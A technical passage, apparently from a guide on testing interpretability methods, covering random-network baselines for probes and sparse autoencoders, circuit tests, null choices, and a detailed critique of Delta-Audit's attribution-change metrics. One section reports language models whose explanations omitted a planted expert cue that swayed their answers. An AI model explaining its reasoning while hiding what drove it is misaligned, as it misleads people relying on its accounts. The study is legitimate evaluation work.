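The sentiment probe received the average of a sentence's token activations. Words such as "awful" indicate the sentiment on their own, and a random network can preserve enough of this information for a probe to use. This probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence that BERT represents sentiment, although BERT may still do so.

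In the place-name task, the random networks kept the trained token embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45, and this fell to about 0.38 after the last random layer. The trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings and ended about 25 standard deviations above the random networks. That number is large partly because the random networks differ so little from one another, so the tester should also report the difference in $R^2$.

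### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained separate SAEs for different layers, each on 100 million tokens, and compared the trained models with four altered versions.

| Version | Change |
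|---|---|
| Step 0 | Pythia's own weights from before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, but with the trained input and output embeddings |
| Control | Trained weights, but fresh noise in place of the embedding each time a token occurs |

To score a latent automatically, a language model read passages in which the latent was active and described what activated it. The model was then given passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marks were in the right places. The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one (0.5 for guessing).

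For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control's stayed near 0.5. The SAEs' reconstruction accuracy was also broadly closer between trained and randomised networks than between either and the control. In another comparison on the one-billion-parameter model, very small SAEs reconstructed the activations much less accurately but got similar description scores.

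The randomised versions of the smallest models, however, scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and randomised models narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained transformer than from a random one.

The trained and randomised models differed most clearly in how many distinct tokens activated a latent. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, which is 0 if only one token activates the latent. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. One latent from a randomised network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark". Its automatic description, which was about nouns for people or entities with authority over something, missed this simple pattern. Only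 the trained network had latents that responded to many different tokens and had accurate descriptions.

The average description score therefore can't show that an SAE has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues' entropy results suggest that SAEs do find more in trained networks than in random ones, and they don't claim otherwise.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) introduces randomness into the SAE but keeps the language model trained. Its baselines test whether the scores depend on what the SAE has learned.

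They began with artificial data whose true features were known: 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Each activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of these features. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents. When all the features were equally common, three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, had latents with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps the same number of latents active for every input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

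In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. In the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 7–9% of features account for about 50–59% of all activations, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without finding the rest. The equal-frequency result is more troubling because differences in frequency can't explain it.

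For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used three baselines. The first freezes random values in the SAE's encoder, which determines when each latent is active. The second freezes the decoder, which holds the latents' directions. The third, the soft-frozen decoder, lets each direction move during training but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. The table gives results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 latents active at a time.

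| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing columns show how accurately a classifier predicts a concept from the one or five most useful latents. Causal editing replaces some latents for one subject with those for another. For example, an edit might aim to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language Parisians speak. On a separate test of automatic descriptions, where guessing scores 0.5, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

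Korznikov and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. No single baseline matches the trained SAE in all four columns, and the best baseline differs from column to column. Across two language models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better on variance explained in all 30 comparisons, on one-latent probing in 21 of 30 and on causal editing in 20 of 30.

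The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. If $u$ is a latent's starting direction and $v$ is any direction perpendicular to it, training can move the latent to $0.8u + 0.6v$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $v$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.02, so the latent can learn a great deal. With a stricter limit of 0.95 on similarity to the starting direction, variance explained fell to 0.69 and one-latent probing to 0.64, while causal editing remained at 0.68.

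The fully frozen decoder is the cleaner baseline. It does nearly as well as the trained SAE at one-latent probing, which is good evidence that this score is a weak test of learned directions. With tens of thousands of latents, some will track a given concept by chance. But the frozen decoder's causal-editing score of 0.55 is only slightly above the 0.5 or so that an edit with no effect would get, because the score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

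### Circuits against random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits. Two were synthetic, in models compiled from programs, so the correct circuit was known. The other four, from trained transformers, continue a repeated sequence (induction), identify the indirect object of a sentence, complete a year so that it is later than one mentioned before (greater-than), and fill in variable names in code documentation (docstring).

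To run a circuit alone, Shi and colleagues give its components their normal inputs from within the circuit and replace everything else with activations from an altered prompt. For "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", the altered prompt has 1901 instead of 1973. To knock the circuit out, they do the reverse. They first applied three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half of the inputs.
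- **Independence:** after the circuit is gone, the remaining network's performance should have no statistical relation to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to it.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
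| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object, greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass in the first two columns means only that the test found no significant evidence against the circuit, so a test with too few inputs could pass a bad circuit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study this kind of error. The equivalence test also needs a rule for ties, because its formula requires the circuit to beat the model on between 40% and 60% of inputs, and a circuit that reproduces the model exactly never beats it.

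The more flexible tests compare a circuit with 100 random circuits from the same trained model. To pass at the 5% significance level, a circuit must be more faithful to the full model than at least 96 of the 100, which is enough evidence that it beats at least 90% of random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful even than random circuits 90% of the model's size. Failing the strict tests therefore doesn't mean that the published circuits are arbitrary. The circuits may be larger than necessary, though, since about half of the greater-than circuit's connections could be removed without loss of faithfulness.

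The knockout results are harder to interpret. Knocking out any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. For the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, however, it also did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This happened when Shi and colleagues inserted activations from an altered prompt but not when they inserted zeros, so the damage depends partly on the replacement values. Knocking out a circuit may also do more damage than knocking out a random one because its components matter for many tasks. To check this, a tester could knock out another task's circuit and compare the damage.

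A circuit can also beat random circuits without being the only good explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies a yes/no input $X$ to two units, $A$ and $B$, and outputs "yes" if either unit is "yes". With $B$ set to "no", $A$ alone still gives the right output, and vice versa, so the circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ are equally faithful. A preference for small circuits would wrongly exclude $\{A, B\}$ and wouldn't decide between the other two. Setting each unit to "no" in turn, while the other works normally, distinguishes the circuits. The network's output doesn't change either time, which only $\{A, B\}$ predicts correctly. $\{A\}$ wrongly predicts a change when $A$ is set to "no", and $\{B\}$ does when $B$ is.

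### Different nulls answer different questions

A high score is evidence of learning only if the null keeps the other possible causes of that score. The main nulls in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* rule out different explanations.

| Null | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The method finds a pattern in any set of labels |
| Random weights throughout | The score comes from the input and the architecture |
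| Random layers, trained embeddings | The score comes from the embeddings |
| One re-initialised block | The score doesn't depend on what that block learned |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The structure was already there at that stage |
| Random rotation of the activations | The result doesn't depend on individual neurons |

The null also has to suit the method. Randomly rotating the activations is a poor null for a linear probe, because a probe with weights $w$ on activations $h$ gives the same output as one with weights $Qw$ on $Qh$ for any rotation $Q$. The probe's accuracy therefore shouldn't change, and the p-value would be 1 however much the network had learned. The same null can be informative for a claim about a single neuron.

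*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how much the choice can matter. The experiment added to multiple-choice questions a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. This cue raised the rate at which three language models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned it. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation behind the explanation still depended on the cue.

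For each pair of options, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction $v$ along which the model's activations changed when the cue named one option instead of the other. The fitted option effects accounted for about 95% of the variance in Llama-3.2-3B on held-out questions. Removing the component along $v$, by replacing the activation $h$ with $h - \langle h, v \rangle v$, shifted the probabilities for the explanation's first token by only 0.28% as much as changing the cue did, though the confidence interval excluded zero.

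Eftekharizadeh compared the real direction with two kinds of null direction. The covariance-matched null is a random direction with the same statistical spread as the activations, and it tests whether a typical direction would have as large an effect. The shuffled-label null repeats the fitting procedure with the option labels scrambled, and it tests whether the procedure would produce the effect without the right labels. The real direction beat the covariance-matched null for all three random seeds. But it failed the shuffled-label test, because the shuffled-label directions reproduced 61–76% of its effect and the rule fixed in advance required the upper confidence limit for this share to be below 50%.

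The shuffled-label null may be stricter than it looks. Its directions are still weighted sums of real differences between activations under one cue and another, so they probably retain information about the cue despite the wrong labels. The failure to beat this null is therefore good evidence that the effect isn't specific to the pair of options, but weaker evidence that it is unrelated to the cue. Eftekharizadeh likewise concludes only that the experiment did not establish a causal role.

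Another precaution is to check the size of each edit, which can differ even between directions of equal length. For $h = (3, 0.1)$, removing the component along $(1, 0)$ changes the activations by 3, while removing the component along $(0, 1)$ changes them by only 0.1. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the criterion in a test that replaced the component instead of removing it. But the edits along the real direction were about three times as large as those for the shuffled-label null and twelve times as large as those for the covariance-matched null, which could explain the result.

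### Real structure in random networks

A method can score well on a random network because it describes that network correctly. Suppose an activation is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a long list of concept strengths, mostly zero, and $D$ holds the concepts' directions. A random layer that multiplies $x$ by $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. The same few concepts are still active, now in the directions $WD$, so an SAE that finds them is correct.

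Heap and colleagues found evidence for this in small experiments, and also found that random networks can make activations sparser. When they passed artificial data through a random two-layer network, SAEs could represent the outputs almost as sparsely for plain Gaussian inputs as for inputs made from sparse features. They leave open whether preserved or added structure explains more of their results on Pythia.

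A probe can succeed on a random network by using real information in the input, so high accuracy on a trained network doesn't by itself show what training added. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 85% accuracy on random networks and 90% on a trained one, the 85% may come from information in the words. Only the extra five points are evidence that training made parts of speech easier to read.

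The difference in scores between trained and random networks can also understate what the trained network has learned. In Heap and colleagues' study, a latent for a single word could get the same description score as one for an abstract idea, so a real difference between the networks showed up in entropy but not in the average score. Anyone who claims to have found abstract features should therefore measure abstractness directly in both networks.

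*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that a better target for a probe is a property that individual words don't give away. One example is whether a passage contains an even number of negations. A linear probe generally can't read this from the count of negations, because the answer alternates as the count rises. A random nonlinear layer might still make it partly readable, so even this task needs a random-network baseline.

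## Does attribution change follow output change?

Most model updates fall between an identical copy and a randomised network, and nobody knows in advance how much their explanations should change. One natural approach compares the attribution change with the output change, assuming that attributions should change most for the inputs whose scores change most. Hemmat and Fatemi built Delta-Audit around this idea.

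### Delta-Audit's 45 comparisons

Hemmat and Fatemi trained five families of classifier on three small datasets: Breast Cancer (569 rows, 30 features, two classes), Wine (178 rows, 13 features, three classes) and Digits (1,797 rows, 64 features, ten classes). They made three changes to each family, which gives 45 pairs of models.

| Family | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Ten times stronger regularisation | L2 or L1 penalty | Two solvers |
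| Support vector machine | Radial or linear kernel | Gamma "scale" or "auto" | Cubic or radial kernel |
| Random forest | 100 or 300 trees | Unlimited depth or depth 5 | Square-root or log feature rule |
| Gradient boosting | Learning rate 0.1 or 0.05 | 100 or 200 trees | Depth 3 or 5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 5 or 10 neighbours | Equal or distance-weighted votes | Two search methods |

The metrics were computed on at most 256 inputs from a held-out 20% of each dataset: 36 for Wine, 114 for Breast Cancer and 256 for Digits.

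The explainer is occlusion on standardised features, with the training mean as the baseline or an average over the mean and the median. Both models explain the class that model B predicts. The score $f$ is the model's decision function, its raw output for that class, if it has one. In scikit-learn, forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers have none, so Hemmat and Fatemi use the log-odds of the predicted probability $p$, with a small constant to keep the result finite:

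$$f = \ln \frac{p + \varepsilon}{1 - p + \varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-9}$$

Two metrics relate explanations to outputs. The first is the coupling, which they call behaviour–attribution coupling (BAC), and the second is the delta conservation error (DCE):

$$\mathrm{BAC} = \mathrm{corr}_x\big(\lVert \Delta\phi(x) \rVert_1,\ \lvert \Delta f(x) \rvert\big), \qquad \mathrm{DCE} = \mathbb{E}_x \Big\lvert \sum_j \Delta\phi_j(x) - \Delta f(x) \Big\rvert$$

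A coupling near 1 means the inputs with the largest output changes also have the largest attribution changes. A conservation error of 0 means the attribution changes add up to the output change for every input.

### Results by family

The first three columns of numbers are the published averages over nine pairs. The last column is a recalculation.

| Family | L1 change | Conservation error | Coupling | Coupling without zero-difference pairs |
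|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 36.23 | 29.61 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Nearest neighbours | 19.36 | 17.97 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Gradient boosting | 9.30 | 5.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Support vector machine | 2.19 | 0.94 | 0.44 | about 0.50 |

The recalculation is needed because five pairs have no difference between the models, so their coupling is undefined. Hemmat and Fatemi give couplings for eight of the nine forest pairs, which total 7.27. Their published average of 0.81 implies a total of about 7.29 for all nine, so the missing pair, the Wine feature rule, must have contributed roughly 0. It is one of the five pairs with no difference, so their code seems to have replaced its undefined coupling with 0, which lowered the forest average from 0.91 to 0.81. The corrected figures for nearest neighbours and support vector machines assume that the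 code did the same there.

Changing from a cubic to a radial kernel on Breast Cancer gave the highest coupling, 0.998, and changing the forest feature rule on Digits gave 0.997. Halving the learning rate of gradient boosting on Wine gave −0.04. The mean and standard deviation for gradient boosting (0.17 and 0.39) imply that at least one pair had a coupling of roughly −0.2 or lower, so its attributions tended to change less where its outputs changed more.

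The largest L1 change, 78.55, came from limiting the depth of a forest on Breast Cancer. The largest redistribution of credit, a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.357, came from deeper gradient boosting on the same data. Hemmat and Fatemi also report that on Wine, the ten features with the largest changes accounted for all of the L1 change in several pairs. Wine has only 13 features, though, so ten of them would account for 77% of the change even if it were spread evenly.

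Hemmat and Fatemi conclude that changes to a model's structure produce large attribution changes in step with its behaviour. They turn this into rules for deciding whether to release an update:

| Verdict | Conditions | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Coupling below 0.2, L1 change in the bottom quartile, top-ten overlap above 0.9, conservation error near 0 | Deploy |
| Behaviour-aligned | Coupling above 0.6, medium or large L1 change | Proceed if accuracy improves, with a short human check |
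| Risky | Coupling below 0.2 with a medium or large L1 change, or divergence above 0.15 | Inspect the features that changed most |

The thresholds are meant as defaults for tabular data, not as universal values. A team with a single update has no quartiles to compare it with. The last rule is also ambiguous about whether high divergence is enough to make an update risky or whether low coupling is required too. Deeper gradient boosting on Breast Cancer, with a divergence of 0.357 and a coupling of 0.35, is risky under the first reading but gets no verdict under the second.

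The project's documentation makes the results harder to interpret. Delta-Audit's *Benchmarks* page lists expected ranges of 0.01 to 0.5 for the conservation error and 0.1 to 2.0 for the L1 change, but the published averages for all five families are above these ranges on both measures. The *Δ-Attribution Concepts* page classes an update as well explained if coupling is high and conservation error is low, and as poorly explained if coupling is low and conservation error is high. It doesn't cover cases where both are high, and forests have the highest values of both.

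### What a complete explainer guarantees

Hemmat and Fatemi note that occlusion lacks completeness, so they don't expect its conservation error to be zero. They recommend switching to a method such as Integrated Gradients when the error is high. But a complete explainer need not bring the error to zero either. Applying completeness to both models, with $b$ as the baseline, and subtracting A's total from B's gives

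$$\sum_j \Delta\phi_j(x) = \big[f_B(x) - f_B(b)\big] - \big[f_A(x) - f_A(b)\big] = \Delta f(x) - \Delta f(b)$$

Substituting this into the definition of the conservation error leaves

$$\mathrm{DCE} = \mathbb{E}_x \lvert \Delta f(b) \rvert$$

The average remains because the explained class varies between inputs, and the baseline has a separate output change for each class. For a complete explainer, the conservation error therefore measures only how far the two models' outputs differ at the baseline.

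Suppose model A is $2x_1$ and model B is $2x_1 + 3$. Every output rises by 3 but every attribution stays the same, so the conservation error is 3. The explanations are still correct, because the added constant doesn't depend on any feature.

The derivation applies to some of the published results. Occlusion is complete for linear models, and the mean of standardised data is zero, so a logistic regression's output at the mean baseline is its intercept. With that baseline, the conservation error for logistic regression is the average difference between the intercepts of A and B, so the 0.53 reported for logistic regression is not evidence that occlusion misdescribed those models.

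A conservation error of zero is just as easy to misread. Delta-Audit's *Frequently Asked Questions* page lists its usual causes as perfect conservation, very small attribution changes and limited numerical precision. Comparing the models $2x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$ with a zero baseline gives a conservation error of zero on any set of inputs, although the models rely on different features.

The remedy is to subtract the baseline's output change:

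$$\mathrm{DCE}^{*} = \mathbb{E}_x \Big\lvert \sum_j \Delta\phi_j(x) - \big[\Delta f(x) - \Delta f(b)\big] \Big\rvert$$

This corrected error is zero for every complete explainer, so a nonzero value points to a fault, a numerical approximation or an explainer that doesn't satisfy completeness. The tester should report $\Delta f(b)$ alongside the corrected error, because the attributions can't show that part of the update.

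Completeness also sets a lower limit on the attribution change. The sum of absolute values is at least as large as the absolute value of the sum, so

$$\lVert \Delta\phi(x) \rVert_1 \ge \lvert \Delta f(x) - \Delta f(b) \rvert$$

So if the output changes by a different amount at the input than at the baseline, at least one attribution must change. Attributions can also change when the output doesn't, as the earlier change from $2x_1$ to $x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$ showed.

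If the output change at the baseline is large, a correct explainer can have a coupling of −1. Let model A be the constant 0 and model B be $x - 3$, with inputs between 0 and 3 and a baseline of 0. The attribution change is $x$ and the size of the output change is $3 - x$, so one falls by as much as the other rises. Correlating the L1 change with $\lvert \Delta f(x) - \Delta f(b) \rvert$ instead gives a coupling of 1.

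### A useless explainer with perfect coupling

A high coupling is weak evidence that the attributions are right. Consider an explainer that divides the output difference equally among all $d$ features:

$$\phi_j(x) = \frac{f(x) - f(b)}{d}$$

The method is complete, but its scores don't indicate which features matter. All its attribution changes have the same sign, so the L1 change equals $\lvert \Delta f(x) - \Delta f(b) \rvert$. If the models agree at the baseline, its coupling is 1 and its conservation error is 0, so every such update counts as well explained under the documentation's guide.

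A correct explainer can score much lower. Take two linear models whose weights all differ by the same amount, some upwards and some downwards, and let the features be independent standard Gaussians with a baseline of zero. The attribution changes are then $d$ independent Gaussian numbers of equal spread, and the output change is their sum. Each number has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{d}$ with that sum, which gives their absolute values a covariance of about $1/(\pi d)$ in standardised units. Adding up the $d$ covariances and dividing by the standard deviations gives

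$$\mathrm{BAC} \approx \frac{1}{(\pi - 2)\sqrt{d}} \approx \frac{0.88}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The coupling falls from 0.24 with 13 features to 0.16 with 30 and 0.11 with 64, even though Occlusion and Integrated Gradients are both exactly right for these models. With 30 features and a sizeable L1 change, Delta-Audit's rules would class the update as risky because of the number of features.

Occlusion can also raise the coupling by itself, because $\Delta f(x)$ is a term in every feature's attribution change. Rounding errors in an identical-model run entered the attribution changes in the same way. This arithmetic may partly explain a high coupling for a forest, whose output jumps as inputs cross the thresholds in its trees.

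### Changes too small to matter

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the coupling would be the same if every attribution change and output change were a million times smaller. This probably explains the Wine gamma pair, which has a coupling of 0.956 even though its two settings should coincide. Its average L1 change is not among the five largest on Wine, so it is at most 4.49, compared with 46.55 for the largest.

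The two models can't have been identical, because the pair is also missing from the list of perfect top-ten overlaps. A plausible cause is that the software stops fitting a support vector machine once the solution is within a set tolerance (0.001 by default in scikit-learn), so a rounding difference in gamma could make it stop at a slightly different solution. The same concern applies to the solver pair for logistic regression, since both solvers minimise the same function and should reach almost the same weights.

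The tester can guard against this by setting a minimum size for the changes before looking at the coupling. Refitting model A on the same rows in a different order gives a noise floor that includes the solver's tolerance. Running one fitted model twice doesn't, because occlusion will show exactly zero difference between the runs. If the L1 and output changes between A and B are no larger than those between two fits of A, the tester should leave the coupling out of the results table.

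### Distance from the baseline

The L1 attribution change and the output change both tend to grow as an input moves away from the baseline. If two linear models agree at the baseline, doubling an input's distance from it in the same direction doubles both changes. Both will then be larger for unusual inputs than for typical ones, whatever the update did.

In the Gaussian example with 30 features, the coupling was 0.16. Moving half of the inputs three times as far from the baseline raises it to 0.53, even though the models and the explainer stay the same.

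The coupling is 0.53 across all inputs, but it falls to 0.16 within each group when the tester splits the inputs into two groups by distance. The tester can also shuffle the output changes among the inputs in each group. This removes any link between an input's own attribution change and its output change but keeps the difference between the groups. The average coupling after shuffling would still be 0.49, so distance accounts for most of the 0.53.

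A plain permutation test shuffles the output changes across all the inputs and ranks the real coupling among the shuffled ones, just as a trained network can be ranked among random ones. This test can't detect the distance effect, but it does show how much coupling chance can produce in a small sample. For roughly Gaussian data, a correlation is significant at the 5% level only if its absolute value exceeds 0.33 on Wine, which has 36 test inputs, 0.18 on Breast Cancer, or 0.12 on Digits. An observed coupling of 0.2 on Wine has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.50, so Delta-Audit's threshold of 0.2 can't separate weak from moderate coupling there. A tester who runs all 45 comparisons also needs to correct for multiple testing. The Bonferroni limit is 0.05/45, or about 0.0011, and a p-value that low requires at least 899 shuffles.

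### Log-odds near certainty

Forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers have the largest attribution changes in Delta-Audit and are also the two families scored by log-odds. Their probabilities often reach exactly 0 or 1. When they do, the constant $\varepsilon$ sets the score to about −20.7 or +20.7.

With five equally weighted neighbours, a majority class scores 0.41 with three votes, 1.39 with four and 20.7 with five. Losing the first of five votes lowers the score by 19.3, and losing the second lowers it by less than 1. A fully grown forest of 200 trees behaves similarly, because each tree normally votes for a single class. The score is 20.7 if all 200 trees agree, 5.3 if one disagrees and 2.9 if ten disagree.

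Small differences between models can therefore produce large changes in attribution. Suppose all of an input's neighbours have the same label in both the five-neighbour and the ten-neighbour model, and overwriting any one of three features brings one neighbour with a different label into the ten nearest but not the five nearest. The five-neighbour model gives those features an attribution of 0, and the ten-neighbour model gives each of them 18.5. The L1 change is 55.6, the output change is 0, and the conservation error is also 55.6. The published figures for this pair on Digits look similar, with an L1 change of 65.81, a conservation error of 60.91 and a coupling of only 0.28.

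The clipping could also raise the coupling between attribution and output changes for forests. When all the trees agree on an input, one vote can shift the output and several attributions by about 15 points, while other inputs change little. These two clusters of inputs would produce a high correlation even if the changes were unrelated within each cluster. Confirming this would require the individual scores, but the forest with the largest L1 change is consistent with it. Five attributions that each change by 15.4 would add up to 77, close to that forest's average of 78.55.

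A simple check is to repeat the analysis with a larger clipping constant, such as $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$, which lowers the log-odds limit from 20.7 to 6.9. If the ranking of the five families changes, the original ranking was due to the clipping. Another option is to add half a vote to each side before taking the log-odds, so that the first dissenter among 200 trees changes the score by 1.1 points instead of 15.4. Whichever score the tester uses, L1 changes are hard to compare between families, because a decision function and a log-odds score have different units.

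### The choice of class

Hemmat and Fatemi also tried explaining the class that model A predicts. This increased the conservation error and reduced the coupling, which they take as support for using B's class. The argument is circular if the coupling is supposed to test the explanations, since they chose B's class because it gives stronger coupling.

On Breast Cancer, the choice of class can't affect either metric. With two classes, the score for one class is the negative of the score for the other, so switching class only reverses the sign of every attribution change and output change, and both metrics use absolute values. On Wine and Digits, only inputs for which the two models predict different classes can contribute to the effect.

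It is better to choose the class based on the question. Explaining B's class helps show why the new model gives its answers, while explaining A's helps show what the update took away. Reporting both shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

### Testing which features changed

None of these precautions would detect the equal-split explainer, because its attribution changes really do result from the output change. Detecting it requires testing features individually or in small sets.

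One test for single models removes random sets of features and correlates the sum of their attributions with the fall in the output. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) replaced the correlation with the average squared error, called infidelity, and allowed random perturbations as well as replacement by a baseline. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the correlation needs both quantities to vary. The squared error can be used even when they don't, and unlike a correlation, it gets worse when the attributions have the right pattern but the wrong size.

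The set-removal form extends to two models. If $x^{\setminus S}$ is the input with the features in the set $S$ overwritten by their baseline values, the error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{S} \bigg[\Big( \sum_{j \in S} \Delta\phi_j(x) - \big[\Delta f(x) - \Delta f(x^{\setminus S})\big] \Big)^2\bigg]$$

When $S$ contains every feature, the expression in brackets is the gap in the corrected conservation error. Smaller sets test whether the credit went to the right features. In the earlier example, where the model changes from $2x_1$ to $x_1 + x_2$, removing $x_1$ at the input $(1, 1)$ takes $\Delta f$ from 0 to 1, so the correct contribution is −1. Occlusion returns −1 and has no error. The equal-split explainer returns 0 because the output change at $(1, 1)$ is zero, so its squared error is 1.

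Occlusion passes by definition whenever $S$ contains one feature, so each set needs at least two. An error on larger sets can mean that the features interact, as in $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where no list of one score per feature can predict every removal. Removing features may also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. It is therefore best to compare the error with that of the equal-split explainer on the same inputs. An explainer that does no better provides little information about which features the update affected.

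### Changing one model by degrees

Comparing two finished models gives a tester only one difference to study. The tester can instead start with one model and perturb it by increasing amounts to see how an explainer responds to small and large changes.

*Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2025) proposes Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF), a measure that compares distortions in a model with distortions in its explanations and is designed to work without a threshold. Its benchmarks on text, images and tables cover local linear approximations, pictures of what a network's features respond to, language models that write explanations, and sparse autoencoders. Some of these are outside the scope of Delta-Audit, whose metrics apply only to lists of feature scores.

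One way to test whether attributions change with outputs is to add random noise to the model's weights at several levels, from zero up to the point where accuracy falls to chance. At each level, the tester makes many independent draws of the noise and measures how far the outputs and the explanations are from those of the original model. The zero level repeats the identical-model run, and the top level resembles the randomisation test.

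Correlating the two distances across noise levels is uninformative because more noise increases both. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights of a linear model with 30 features, each 1 or −1, leads to the same arithmetic as the earlier Gaussian example. Across draws at one noise level, the correlation between the L1 attribution change and the output change is 0.16. Pooling equal numbers of draws from that level and one three times as high raises it to 0.53. If the tester first averages over many draws at each level, the correlation is 1 because both averages grow in proportion to the noise. The equal-split explainer would also get 1, as would an explainer with every sign reversed.

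The tester should therefore calculate the correlation separately at each noise level and compare it with the result for the equal-split explainer. Plotting the two distances against the noise level can also reveal a range where the outputs have clearly changed but the explanation is still within its noise floor. An explainer with such a range can't be relied on to detect updates of that size, even if it passes the full randomisation test.

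The measure of distance also affects these curves. Hedström and colleagues criticise existing evaluations for ignoring the non-linear geometry of models and explanations, a problem that appears even in a classifier's probability. A rise from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while a rise from 0.989 to 0.999, also 0.01 in probability, adds 2.4. Attributions computed for probabilities will therefore change by a different amount from those computed for log-odds after the same update, so the tester has to measure outputs and attributions on the same scale before comparing them.

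## Does explanation change follow accuracy change?

Accuracy is a coarser measure of behaviour than the output change, because opposite changes cancel out. Suppose that, on 1,000 cases, model B corrects 50 of model A's mistakes (fixes) and gets 50 cases wrong that A got right (regressions). The two models have the same accuracy, although 100 answers changed between right and wrong.

### Fixes and regressions

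If $F$ is the share of cases that are fixes and $R$ the share that are regressions, accuracy changes by $F - R$, while the share of answers that change in correctness is $F + R$. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) shows that accuracy can stay the same while many answers change in correctness. If both models have accuracy $\alpha$, the share of cases that both get right can be anywhere from $\max(0, 2\alpha - 1)$ to $\alpha$. At 60% accuracy, that share is between 20% and 60%, so up to 80% of answers could have changed in correctness. At 95% accuracy, the maximum is 10%.

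Such cancellation is common in compressed language models. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compression usually changed accuracy by 2% or less, but could change 5% or more of the answers. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) analysed 1,707 evaluations of compressed models and found 145 with exactly the same accuracy as the original model. In 128 of those, some answers had become correct and equally many had become incorrect. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 questions, 34 answers changed in each direction, although exact ties are more likely to occur by chance on a small set.

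Many of these changes probably happen on questions where the model was almost undecided. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) models compression as independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, on the score of each possible answer. If $\rho(0)$ is the density of cases whose top two scores are tied, then for small $\sigma$

$$\text{share of changed choices} \approx \frac{\rho(0)\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

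With $\rho(0) = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, about 1.1% of choices change. A tiny change in a model can therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one while barely changing the attributions.

Counts of changed answers also need a noise floor. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work that counts only the changes beyond those caused by restarting the model, switching software or altering the batch size.

Hemmat and Fatemi include a metric in Delta-Audit that separates fixes from regressions. It starts from the ten features with the highest permutation importance for model B, which measures how much performance falls when the values of one feature are shuffled across rows. If $T$ is this set, the metric reports the share of the attribution change that falls on it, once for fixes and once for regressions:

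$$\frac{\sum_{j \in T} \lvert \Delta\phi_j(x) \rvert}{\lVert \Delta\phi(x) \rVert_1}$$

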